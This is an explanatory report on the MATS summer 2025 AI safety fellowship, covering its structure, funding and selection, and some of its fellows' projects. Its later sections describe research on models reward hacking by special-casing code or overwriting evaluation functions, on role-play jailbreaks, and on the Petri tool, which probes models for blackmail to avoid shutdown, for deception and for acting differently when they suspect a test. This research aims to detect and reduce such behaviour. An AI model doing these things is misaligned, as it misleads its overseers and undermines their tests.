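# The Summer 2025 Cohort of the MATS AI Safety Fellowship (MATS 8.0)

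## What the summer 2025 programme was and how its ten weeks ran

MATS is a fellowship that pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced researchers, who supervise them through a full-time project. AI safety here covers getting AI systems to do what people intend (alignment), protecting the systems from theft and attack (security), and designing the laws, treaties and company rules that apply to them (governance). The eighth edition, MATS 8.0, ran from 16 June to 22 August 2025 in Berkeley, California, and London. In its list of the cohort's research projects, MATS (2025) counted 98 participants and 57 mentors. MATS called the participants "scholars" at the time and now calls them "fellows".

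### Origins and purpose

The programme began as a trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), with the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. According to SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, the aim was to increase the number of people working on alignment theory. In the last phase of the trial, each participant distilled and expanded on an existing piece of research, usually a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for the field). Hubinger was still mentoring in 2025.

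MATS stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars in the trial and ML Alignment & Theory Scholars by 2025. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, the name used on the Alignment Forum's *SERI MATS* page and in the analysis of fellow selection by MATS (2026). The change makes sense, since most of the 2025 projects were experiments on language models and only a minority were theory.

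MATS's purpose has changed less than its name. MATS (2026) describes itself as a nonprofit "dedicated to solving the talent pipeline bottleneck" in alignment and security research. Its retrospective on the winter 2023-24 cohort similarly described its theory of change as expanding the talent pipeline by equipping people for AI safety work. In MATS's view, the field has too few people able to do the work, and many more could do it with training. The fellowship's design follows fairly directly from this view, since it provides the supervisor, income, computing resources and colleagues that a newcomer working alone tends to lack.

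### Size and mentors

The first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors, according to MATS's page for that edition. MATS's *Winter 2024* page lists 63 fellows and 20 mentors for winter 2023-24. In its account of how it selected mentors for the following winter, MATS expected to accept 80 fellows. The number of fellows fell from 98 in summer 2025 to 87 in winter 2026, when there were more than 50 mentors, according to MATS's (2026) report on that winter's symposium. MATS announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors for summer 2026 and called that edition its largest to date.

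| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023-24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Winter 2024-25 | 80 (planned) | – | – |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | 1.7 or less |
| Summer 2026 | 120 (announced) | 100 (announced) | 1.2 |

The number of fellows roughly tripled between summer 2022 and summer 2025, while the number of mentors grew eightfold. MATS ran two cohorts in 2025 and has announced a move to three a year (MATS, 2026).

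The average of 1.7 fellows per mentor understates how many people a typical fellow shared a mentor with, because a mentor with eight fellows counts only once in the average. In the provisional allocation for winter 2024-25, MATS found that the median fellow would have a mentor with three fellows. The summer 2025 posters show a similar spread. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, appears as mentor on four posters with eight fellows in total, while many other mentors appear on one poster with one fellow.

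In the application notice for the cohort, MATS (2025) said it had mentors from three AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), one government body (the UK AI Security Institute) and several nonprofits and university centres: Redwood Research, Apollo Research, GovAI, the AI Futures Project, the TASP centre at the think tank RAND, and CHAI at the University of California, Berkeley. MATS published the notice in the spring, before the cohort began, and was describing its mentors in general. The project list can only partly confirm these affiliations for the cohort, because it names 45 of the 57 mentors and gives no employers. One clear match is Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, who supervised a project on monitoring AI agents.

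### The ten weeks

MATS expected fellows to work about 40 hours a week, with some room to arrive late or leave early. The notice describes the programme as based in Berkeley, where MATS provided housing and an office. *MATS Summer 2025 Applications Closing Soon!* (Ha, 2025), a message from MATS's operations staff, lists both Berkeley and London as locations. Six fellows were in neither city and presented their work remotely.

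Each fellow met a mentor for at least an hour a week and exchanged messages with them on Slack. Ha said two hours was typical. MATS warned applicants that mentors differ in how much they influence the choice of project, whether they focus on low-level details or overall strategy, whether they care more about outputs or process, and how available they are. One fellow could therefore have spent the summer on a project that a mentor had largely specified, while another looked for a question to work on.

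MATS's research managers filled some of the gap. They hold one-to-one check-ins with fellows, coach them on research and help when a project gets stuck. MATS introduced the role in winter 2023-24 to replace a looser model called Scholar Support. According to MATS, research managers under the new model checked in with fellows every week and gave mentors structured reports on them. Mentors in that earlier cohort seem to have found this moderately useful. In a survey MATS reported afterwards, the median mentor valued research management at $3,000 and said it had saved them four productive hours and let them accomplish 10% more. These figures are weak evidence of the size of the effect in 2025, because they are mentors' own guesses about how they would have done without research managers, and the earlier cohort had a third as many mentors as the summer 2025 cohort.

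MATS held seminars and workshops two or three times a week, as well as networking events with researchers from the San Francisco Bay Area. Fellows in Berkeley shared an office, meals and housing. MATS also employed community managers. In earlier editions, it had held at least one social event a week, as well as short informal talks by fellows about their research interests. MATS argued that this community was an advantage over independent remote work, because fellows would find future collaborators and learn about other research agendas.

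The summer was structured around two milestones. The first was a research plan, which fellows wrote partway through, before they had most of their results. It had to set out a threat model or risk factor (an account of how AI might cause harm), a theory of change (how the proposed research would make that harm less likely) and the work the fellow intended to do. The plan guided the remaining weeks. MATS also used it to choose ten teams to give talks at the closing symposium and to help decide which fellows could stay on.

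The second milestone was a poster presentation at the symposium on 22 August, the last day of the programme. According to the application notice, the presentation was to last ten minutes. Members of the local AI safety community came for the ten spotlight talks and the posters. MATS reported that every fellow contributed to the poster session. The remote fellows had two separate online sessions, where research managers and peers asked questions.

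Ten weeks is short for a research project, and MATS appears to have agreed, since it advertised a twelve-week programme when it opened applications for the next cohort.

### Tracks and posters

MATS sorts its research into tracks, broad areas that each group several mentors' agendas. Six is the better count for the summer 2025 cohort, although MATS refers to an "established five-track structure" on its page for the cohort. The project list has six headings. MATS was probably repeating the previous winter's scheme, which had five tracks and did not include security. By summer 2025 security had its own heading, with eight posters and two spotlight talks, and the winter 2026 symposium used the same six categories.

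Oversight and control covers ways to supervise AI systems and to limit the damage if one works against its operators. Evaluations are tests of what models can do and tend to do. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Governance and strategy covers policy, forecasting and scenarios. Security covers attacks on AI systems and attacks that use them. MATS defines agency as modelling optimal agents, how they interact and how some agents can be aligned with others. In practice, this means work on cooperation between AI systems, the mathematical foundations of agency and how a system could learn human values.

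| Track | Posters, summer 2025 | Share | Spotlight talks | Posters, winter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 21 | 30% | 4 | 13 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 20% | 1 | 6 |
| Interpretability | 11 | 15% | 1 | 17 |
| Agency | 9 | 13% | 1 | 6 |
| Governance and strategy | 8 | 11% | 1 | 8 |
| Security | 8 | 11% | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 71 | 100% | 10 | 54 |

All ten talks and all six remote presentations correspond to posters in the list, so they add no projects to the 71. The posters carry 88 different names, ten fewer than the number of fellows, although every fellow is said to have taken part. Perhaps some fellows contributed without a credit. Every poster in the agency, governance and security tracks has a single author, and all the teams of two or three worked in the other three tracks.

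Interpretability's modest share fits what MATS said after winter 2023-24, that it would shift its portfolio away from "such a large interpretability dominance" and begin to support governance mentors. But interpretability was the largest category again in winter 2026. The boundaries between tracks are also loose. Projects on chains of thought, the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer, appear under evaluations, interpretability, and oversight and control. Mauricio Baker supervised two projects on verifying how AI developers use their computing power, and MATS filed one under governance and the other under security. So a difference of two or three posters between tracks probably means very little.

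### What fellows received and who paid

Each fellow received a stipend of $12,000, which AI Safety Support, a separate organisation, paid on completion of the programme. Over ten weeks of 40 hours, that is $30 an hour. Fellows also received accommodation, travel reimbursement, office space and computing resources, though MATS did not state the computing budget in its notice. MATS (2024) had offered the same stipend the previous winter. For summer 2026, MATS raised the stipend to $15,000 but lengthened the programme to twelve weeks, so the weekly rate rose only from $1,200 to $1,250. The more notable change was that MATS published a compute budget, of $12,000 per fellow.

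MATS publishes its donations by year and does not assign them to editions, so the cohort's funders are harder to identify. MATS's *Financial Transparency* page lists cash gifts totalling about $20.9 million for 2025, more than three times the 2024 total of about $6.2 million. About $20.0 million of the 2025 money, or 96%, came from two closely connected donors, Coefficient Giving and the Good Ventures Foundation. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz (GiveWell, 2017, since updated). The next largest donors were the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, MATS's fiscal sponsor before 2024, with $450,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with $289,000.

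Good Ventures gave about $4.6 million in early May, six weeks before the programme began. The largest gift of the year, $11.8 million from Coefficient Giving, arrived on 23 July, when the programme was half over, and another $3.6 million followed in September. Some of this money must have been for the extension and later cohorts. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures were very probably the main funders of summer 2025, but the accounts do not show what the cohort cost or what share of it they covered.

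### The extension phase

At the end of the summer, fellows could apply for a further 6 to 12 months of research, which MATS labels 8.1 for this cohort. The extension MATS described in 2024 lasted only four months. MATS based acceptance largely on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the research plan, in which neither the fellow nor the reviewer knew who the other was. The two complement each other reasonably well, because a mentor has watched the fellow work but may also want to keep a useful collaborator, while an anonymous reviewer has no such stake but sees only the plan. Of the 98 fellows, 75 went on to the extension, where MATS expected them to work with a high degree of autonomy.

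The extension took place in London by default. MATS gave no reason in the notice, but past practice and visa rules are both likely reasons. London had hosted extensions since the early days, when Open Philanthropy recommended a $457,380 grant to Conjecture, an AI company, to provide office space and operations support there for a cohort that had started in Berkeley. Most of the fellows who extended after winter 2023-24 also worked in London, at the shared office LISA.

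The visa rules would have made a long stay in Berkeley difficult for many fellows. About half of MATS's participants come from outside the United States, according to MATS. The 2025 notice directed them to either the visa waiver scheme, which allows a stay of up to 90 days, or a B-1 visa, which allows up to 180. The main programme took 68 days, and the shortest extension was six months. After the main programme, a fellow on the waiver would have had about three weeks left, and a fellow on a B-1 less than four months.

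## How mentors and fellows were chosen

MATS's staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so MATS leaves most judgements about research to specialists. In what it calls a "chain of trust", MATS picks advisors, the advisors rate prospective mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects. MATS published the procedure it had used for winter 2024-25 and said it would choose mentors for summer 2025 in nearly the same way. It gave detailed figures only for the winter cohort.

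### Mentors and the advisors who rated them

For winter 2024-25, 87 people applied to be mentors. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have 80. To find advisors, MATS listed about 100 candidates, invited about 30 and chose the 12 who were available. The advisors came from AI companies' safety teams, research nonprofits, policy think tanks and grantmakers. Most worked in several fields. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weak points), six on interpretability, and only one on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agency.

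Advisors mostly rated applicants whose research they knew well. They could give each applicant an overall rating from 1 to 10, suggest a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, and state their confidence. They could also flag conflicts of interest and add notes. The median applicant had four reviews, and all but one late applicant had at least three.

MATS then averaged the ratings, taking into account the raters' confidence and conflicts of interest. It generally accepted everyone rated 7 or above and some of those between 5 and 7. It chose from the lower group to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its sample of advisors was biased. In neglected areas, it paid special attention to the advisors who specialised in them. The cut-offs also depended on how many fellows MATS wanted. Ratings from research managers and former fellows also affected how many fellows returning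 mentors got.

As an exception, MATS accepted one very prominent researcher who came forward after it had expected to finalise the numbers. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so it gave more fellows to other mentors and drew on a waiting list, but it finished with 77 fellows instead of 80.

| Track, winter 2024-25 | Mentor applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
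| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Total | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 |

Interpretability researchers had the lowest acceptance rate even though half the advisors worked on interpretability, which is some evidence that advisors didn't simply favour their own field. But control also had six advisors, and its applicants had the highest acceptance rate. (The applicants in MATS's breakdown add up to 86, one short of its total.)

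For summer 2025, 115 people applied to be mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2025* page. The cohort had 57 mentors, so MATS accepted about half of the applicants. The applicant pool was a third larger than the previous winter's, and the acceptance rate was slightly higher. The rate fell to 27% for winter 2026.

At first MATS did not name its advisors. One reader commented on its post that facts such as how many advisors work on control, or at AI companies, are not enough for an outsider to audit the chain. The reader wanted MATS to name the advisors, or at least let them choose to go public. MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisors without their consent, and that anonymity lets people rate others honestly without fear of reprisals, as in academic peer review. The reader answered that anonymous peer review is a recent invention without a great track record.

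MATS later named ten of the twelve: Neel Nanda, Marius Hobbhahn, Buck Shlegeris, Lee Sharkey, Ethan Perez, Adam Gleave, Lewis Hammond, Lawrence Chan, Michael Aird and Alex Lawsen. The other two asked not to be named. All ten also advised on summer 2025, joined by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Ben Garfinkel, Caspar Oesterheld, Jesse Clifton and Nate Thomas.

The reader seems to have been right about the aggregate facts, and most advisors apparently did not mind being named publicly. From the names, an outsider can see that Nanda and Hobbhahn, for example, were both advisors and mentors for this cohort. MATS did not count advisors' ratings of themselves, but an advisor could still favour a collaborator or an approach similar to their own, and only the individual ratings would reveal that. MATS has a decent reason to keep those ratings private, since the advisors are rating their peers in a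 small field.

### How fellows applied

Applications for most mentors opened on 19 March 2025 and closed on 18 April. Candidates filled out a general application and then applied to particular mentors, who reviewed their applicants independently. MATS said that answers to mentors' questions and previous research experience would count most. It warned that some questions were quite hard and that one strong application could be worth more than several moderate ones. Its ideal applicant had research experience (generally at postgraduate level) or a background suited to policy work, wanted a career in AI safety, and knew the field about as well as someone who had taken an introductory alignment course. MATS encouraged people to apply even if they did not meet all these criteria.

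The next steps depended on the stream, meaning a mentor or small group of mentors with a shared research agenda and the fellows who work on it. Some streams asked for a coding test, an interview or other work. In July 2025, MATS told applicants for the following cohort that it did not standardise these steps, and that every mentor could see what an applicant had sent to other streams. Streams also did their own reviewing for summer 2024. One applicant that year wrote in *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* that they answered questions for 13 mentors and got interviews with three of them, then accepted an offer from another mentor whose questions they had not had time to answer.

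Nanda recruited on an earlier schedule, inviting applications on 6 February with a deadline of 28 February (Nanda, 2025, *MATS Applications + Research Directions I'm Currently Excited About*). He needed the extra time because he puts candidates through a training phase before making his final choice. He also asks applicants to do a small research project instead of relying on their CVs. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, said in a January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that the project takes about ten hours and that MATS likes such tests because they are as close as possible to the actual research. Five people who went through Nanda's training phase but didn't get a place in his stream found other mentors in the cohort.

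### How many applied

MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who entered the first stage, compared with 33% in summer 2022, when it first held open applications. With 98 fellows, the 4.3% rate implies about 2,280 first-stage applicants. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications, so over a third of those who started seem not to have finished. The 98 fellows are 6.7% of those who finished, which is a more useful figure for a serious applicant. For MATS's most recent intake, Kidd gave similar rates of 4% to 5% for people who filled out the first form and 6.5% to 7% for those who went on to apply to streams.

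Of those who completed an application, 36% had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification, 33% a master's and 27% a doctorate. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports a pass rate of 7.0% among 597 men and 5.3% among 228 women. The 95% confidence intervals (5.2% to 9.4% for men and 3.0% to 9.0% for women) overlap so much that the gap could easily be due to chance.

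### The May 2026 analysis

Most of the evidence on whether this process picked the right people comes from one collection of 31 analyses, which MATS dated 10 May 2026. The collection covers five cohorts, has no named author and is inconsistent in places. It describes the summer 2026 programme as having just started, although the programme began in June. According to its commentary, the share of applicants with doctorates is shrinking, but in its table the share rises from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, then drops to 8% in the last cohort. That drop may well be an artefact, because the education levels for the last cohort add up to only 75%.

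Some of the wrong numbers in the commentary probably come from an older study of the summer 2025 cohort, which the analysis mentions. The tables are a better guide because they give sample sizes and often confidence intervals.

### The CodeSignal finding

CodeSignal is a standardised, timed programming test. Of the 1,454 people who completed applications for summer 2025, 894 had a CodeSignal score. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found that these scores predicted whether applicants got in, but not how well mentors rated the fellows' work.

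MATS measured how well the test predicted admission using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. A useless test gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. The AUC for this cohort was 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.76 (0.77 in the commentary). The figure is less exact than it looks, partly because MATS lacked true offer data for the cohort and instead used whether applicants had passed the mentors' bar, which 72 of the 894 had. MATS also counted the scores of people caught cheating as zero, which probably raised the AUC a little, since presumably few of them were admitted.

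For performance, MATS used Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how closely the fellows' ranking by test score matches their ranking by mentor rating. If nobody is tied, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of fellows and d is the difference between a fellow's two ranks. The result ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones, and is about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For 70 fellows the correlation was −0.18, so better scores went with slightly worse ratings. The sample is small, though, and the usual approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.40 to +0.05, which includes zero.

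| Cohort | AUC for admission | Applicants | Rank correlation with mentor rating | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024-25 | 0.71 | 499 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | 894 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | 924 | +0.02 | 71 |

MATS called the lack of a link between test scores and mentor ratings a robust finding and significant evidence against scoring applicants on the test. The pattern held across three cohorts. But the correlation was calculated only for people who were admitted, and admitting people partly on a score can hide that score's link with performance.

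In an invented example, nine people apply, one for each combination of coding and research scores from 1 to 3. Each person's performance, if admitted, would equal their coding score plus twice their research score. The programme admits everyone whose two scores total at least 5. The table gives each person's performance, with the three admitted applicants in bold.

| | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Coding 3 |
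|---|---|---|---|
| Research 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Research 2 | 5 | 6 | **7** |
| Research 3 | 7 | **8** | **9** |

Coding skill helps here. Among all nine applicants, average performance rises from 5 to 6 to 7 as the coding score goes up, and the coding score predicts admission with an AUC of 0.83. Among the three people admitted, however, coding score and performance have zero correlation. The one with a coding score of 2 performs at 8, and the two with a score of 3 perform at 7 and 9, which also averages 8. The link disappears because anyone admitted with a weaker coding score must have made up for it with research ability. If the applicant who is strong at both takes a job elsewhere, the better coder of the remaining two performs worse.

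Something like this may have happened in summer 2025. The test scores had almost no correlation with mentors' ratings of research execution (−0.08), but they correlated negatively with ratings of AI safety knowledge and of mission alignment, meaning commitment to MATS's purpose (−0.33 each). One would expect this if mentors accepted some weaker programmers because those applicants knew and cared more about AI safety. But the correlations with knowledge and alignment were only +0.05 and −0.14 the following winter, so chance may also have played a part.

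MATS recognised the same difficulty in another analysis. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* covers 87 applicants for summer 2026 who took a five-hour engineering test for a stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI. Their CodeSignal scores correlated weakly with their test scores (+0.15). MATS warned that all 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlations would probably be higher among applicants in general. This warning applies at least as much to the mentor ratings.

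The finding is therefore some evidence against the test being very useful, but it doesn't prove that the test is useless. With an AUC of 0.70, scores still vary a lot among the people admitted, and a strong link with performance would be more likely to show up than a weak one. MATS could find out how useful the test is by admitting a few applicants without looking at their scores. Until then, dropping the test may be reasonable, since it takes applicants' time and MATS has no good evidence that it improves the choice of fellows.

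### What the mentor ratings measure

The result also depends on what the ratings measure. Mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment, and MATS averaged the four ratings. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor accounts for 66% of the variation in this cohort's ratings, and that all four ratings contribute to it about equally. MATS interprets this as a halo effect, in which a mentor who thinks well of a fellow gives high marks for everything. Some of the overlap could be real, because good researchers may also know more about the field. Either way, the average mostly measures the mentor's overall opinion of the fellow.

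The mentors' ratings were also close together. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* gives a mean of 7.2 out of 10 for the cohort, with the middle half between about 6.6 and 7.8. Many mentors had only one or two fellows, so a half-point gap between two fellows may just mean that one had a stricter mentor. MATS reports 106 evaluated fellows in one place, eight more than the cohort had, so it may have counted some people twice.

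Mentor ratings are so noisy that no application form could predict them very well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines the CodeSignal score, education, counts of the applicant's areas of experience, and reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation. For 67 fellows, these features together explained 34% of the variance in mentor ratings. But according to the accompanying text, application features explain less than 25%, and MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* gives the sample as 58 fellows, not 67.

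The 34% in the table is the better figure for what MATS calculated, but it probably overstates how well MATS could predict the performance of new fellows, because MATS tested the model on the same 67 people it had used to fit it. The model has about nine features, and nine columns of random numbers would explain around 14% of the variance by chance in a group that size. The standard correction lowers 34% to about 23%. In MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?*, a model with fewer features explained 20% of the variance among 86 fellows. Applications therefore seem to help predict who will do well, but most of the differences between admitted fellows came from something else, such as the project, the fit with the mentor, or how strictly the mentor marked.

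### The move to central review

By summer 2026 MATS had moved the first rounds of selection away from the mentors. MATS describes the review for summer 2025 as fully decentralised and the one for winter 2026 as partly central. (The regression for summer 2025 nevertheless includes central review scores, which MATS may have added afterwards.)

MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* explains the new process. About 2,200 people applied. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and language models then graded the rest against a rubric. In the empirical track, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS discounted research experience that was far from the work of the applicant's chosen streams. Roughly the top 600 went on to the streams, which still ranked their own applicants. MATS made about 120 offers.

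The total score predicted whether at least one stream would rank an applicant, with an AUC of 0.82 over the whole pool. That figure is partly circular, since applicants with low scores rarely reached the streams. Among all applicants who reached the streams, the AUC was 0.68.

A central review puts every applicant through the same first screen and saves mentors from reading hundreds of weak applications. The drawback is that one rubric has to serve streams that need different skills. MATS found that mathematics and research skills mattered more for interpretability streams, while software engineering and soft skills mattered more for control and oversight streams. The rubric can also reject an unusual candidate whom a mentor might have chosen after reading the application.

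MATS has kept central review since, and it still uses coding tests. For winter 2027, it lists a three-to-five-hour assessment for the empirical track. Mentors rank the applicants who reach them, applicants rank the streams, and a matching process uses both rankings to decide offers.

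## What the fellows produced

Five projects, presented on six of the 71 posters, fairly represent the range of the cohort's work. They come from four of the six tracks and use very different methods: changing a model's training prompts, measuring its internal activity, testing it with another model, filtering its training data, and writing a scenario. The five are not ranked. All of them led to a finished paper, tool or essay, so they are not a random sample, and none was among the ten spotlight talks.

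The fellows showed early work on 22 August. The abstracts MATS published on 9 September are only a few sentences long and contain hardly any figures. Most of the results below appeared later, usually under a new title and often with more co-authors.

| Poster title, August 2025 | Fellow | Track | Finished version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing the Training Prompt to Reduce Reward Hacking | Victor Gillioz | Oversight and control | Post, October 2025; conference paper, 2026 |
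| Decimating Reward-Hacking by Encouraging the Model to Hack | Ariana Azarbal | Oversight and control | Same post and paper |
| Persona Subspace: What is the Assistant? | Christina Lu | Interpretability | Paper, January 2026 |
| Petri: Finding Examples of Misalignment in 20 Minutes or Less | Kai Fronsdal | Evaluations | Software, October 2025 |
| Shaping Capabilities via Data Filtering | Neil Rathi | Oversight and control | Paper, early 2026 |
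| AI-Enabled Coup | Alex Kastner | Governance and strategy | Essay, October 2025 |

### Recontextualization

Developers train language models partly by scoring their answers and reinforcing the ones that score well. Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the intended task, for example by writing code that only works on the test cases. Developers can try to fix the scoring, but they often don't know where the flaws are. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (2025), Azarbal and Gillioz, supervised by Alex Turner, present a way to reduce reward hacking without changing the scoring.

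First, the model answers under a prompt p₁ that discourages the bad behaviour, for instance by asking it to be honest. The developer then uses the flawed scoring to pick out the best answers, swaps p₁ for a prompt p₂ that permits or encourages the bad behaviour, and trains the model as if it had been answering p₂. Ordinary training draws an answer y from the model's distribution π(y | p) under a prompt p, and raises π(y | p) if y scores well. Recontextualization draws y from π(y | p₁) and raises π(y | p₂) if y scores well.

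Encouraging a model to hack can help stop it hacking because the encouragement comes only after the model has answered. Most answers should be honest, because the first prompt asked for honesty, and training on them under the second prompt teaches the model to behave well even when it has permission not to. If a hacked answer slips through, the model learns to hack when told to, which is less harmful than learning to hack unprompted. When the fellows did the reverse, sampling answers under an encouraging prompt and removing the encouragement for training, the model became a reward hacker even though the scoring made no mistakes.

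In one experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the fellows trained it on the answers that scored highest on a crude measure such as keyword use. Ordinary training taught the model to game the measure, but recontextualization prevented this. A general prompt about overfitting worked better than one that named the exact exploit, which is encouraging because developers rarely know the exploit in advance.

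Another early result is weaker than it first looked. The fellows trained a small Llama model with a lie detector that caught 70% of lies, and recontextualization reduced lying. They later found that random prompts worked about as well. The mismatch between the two prompts had made the training algorithm ignore many updates, and this alone reduced the lying. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference. Its abstract lists success against overfitting to evaluation criteria, special-casing code to pass incorrect tests, overwriting evaluation functions, and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), but not against lying.

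Recontextualization did worse than ordinary training when the lie detector caught 95% of lies, so it may be a poor choice when the scoring is already good. It also made models slightly worse at following precise instructions, by about 2% in the sycophancy experiment. This is unsurprising, because the method trains models on answers that don't do what the prompt asked. Nobody yet knows what effects it has over very long training runs.

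Alex Cloud, a former fellow who took a job at Anthropic, supervised the stream with Turner.

### The Assistant Axis

A chatbot can play a pirate or a therapist, but by default it plays a helpful assistant. Lu wanted to know where that default character sits among all the characters a model can play. MATS listed Joe Benton as her mentor in August, but he is not an author of the finished paper. Three of Lu's four co-authors are from Anthropic.

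In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three openly available models play 275 roles. They asked the same 240 questions under each of five prompts per role, for 1,200 answers per role. Another language model checked which answers were in character. For those answers, the researchers averaged the role-playing model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes, to get a vector for the role. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which these vectors differed most.

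The first direction was very similar in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lie towards one end, and reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default assistant is only 3% of the way in from the reviewers' end, but it is much nearer the middle on each of the next nine directions. The researchers therefore defined the "Assistant Axis" as the default assistant's average activation minus the average for the roles. When they pushed models away from the assistant end, the models more readily claimed to be someone else, and Qwen, for example, said it had been born in São Paulo.

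Lu and colleagues also tracked models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed near the assistant end when the user wanted help with code or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. Models far from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one conversation, Llama eventually endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

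To prevent this, the researchers set a floor on how far a model can move from the assistant end, a technique they call activation capping. If h is the activation, v the axis (scaled to length 1) and τ the floor, the rule is:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along the axis. If the floor is 5 and the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and moves the position up to 5. If the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes.

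Capping several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to misbehave by giving it a character to play) by nearly 60%, with no loss on four ability benchmarks. Before capping, these jailbreaks worked between 65% and 89% of the time, so many harmful answers remained. The reduction is probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the best of many settings partly by their results on the same jailbreaks. None of the models was a leading one or used step-by-step reasoning, and the users were simulated.

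Lu's August abstract already described the map of roles and the assistant direction, but not drift or capping, the two findings with the clearest practical use. It also described the roles as forming a "cone" around the assistant, an idea that does not appear in the final abstract or conclusion.

Other researchers soon built on the axis. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar one to study which internal features move a model towards other personas. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) addresses a gap in the original study, which covered only English. Its title suggests that an axis measured in English may need adjusting before anyone uses it to monitor a model in another language.

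### Petri

Fronsdal's poster, with Stephen McAleer as mentor, presented a tool for testing how a model behaves, such as whether it would blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Testing this by hand takes weeks, because a researcher has to invent a company, write its emails, build fake tools, run the model and read the transcripts. The tool cut this work to 10 to 20 minutes. Anthropic released it as open-source software in October 2025.

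Petri uses three models. The researcher writes a short "seed instruction" in plain language, and an auditor model turns it into a scenario. The auditor then talks to the target model, playing the user and faking the results of any tools. If a line of questioning fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another. A judge model then scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy and other traits, so the researcher can start with the most worrying cases. Testing one idea can take minutes. A run of all 170 or more built-in seeds typically takes a few hours, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the software's current documentation.

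For the launch, Anthropic tested 14 models on 111 seeds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. This ranking deserves some caution because Anthropic made both the test and Sonnet 4.5, which often speculated that it was being tested.

The whistleblowing experiments were more informative because they changed one factor at a time. The auditor gave each target model a routine office job and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Models reported the wrongdoing more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and, to a lesser extent, when the company's leaders were complicit. Some tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggested that the models were following a familiar story more than trying to prevent harm.

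A model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. To address this, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used more realistic seeds and a classifier that makes the auditor rewrite implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%. This figure counts only cases where a model stated its suspicion, so unstated awareness may have fallen by less. The added realism also made some models overlook opportunities for bad behaviour among the ordinary material, so a lower score could mean that a model had missed those opportunities.

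The same release added 70 seeds. By the time of Petri 3.0, Anthropic had used the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. Anthropic then handed development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people would see the results as neutral. Mitchell (2026) reported the move on 8 May in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*.

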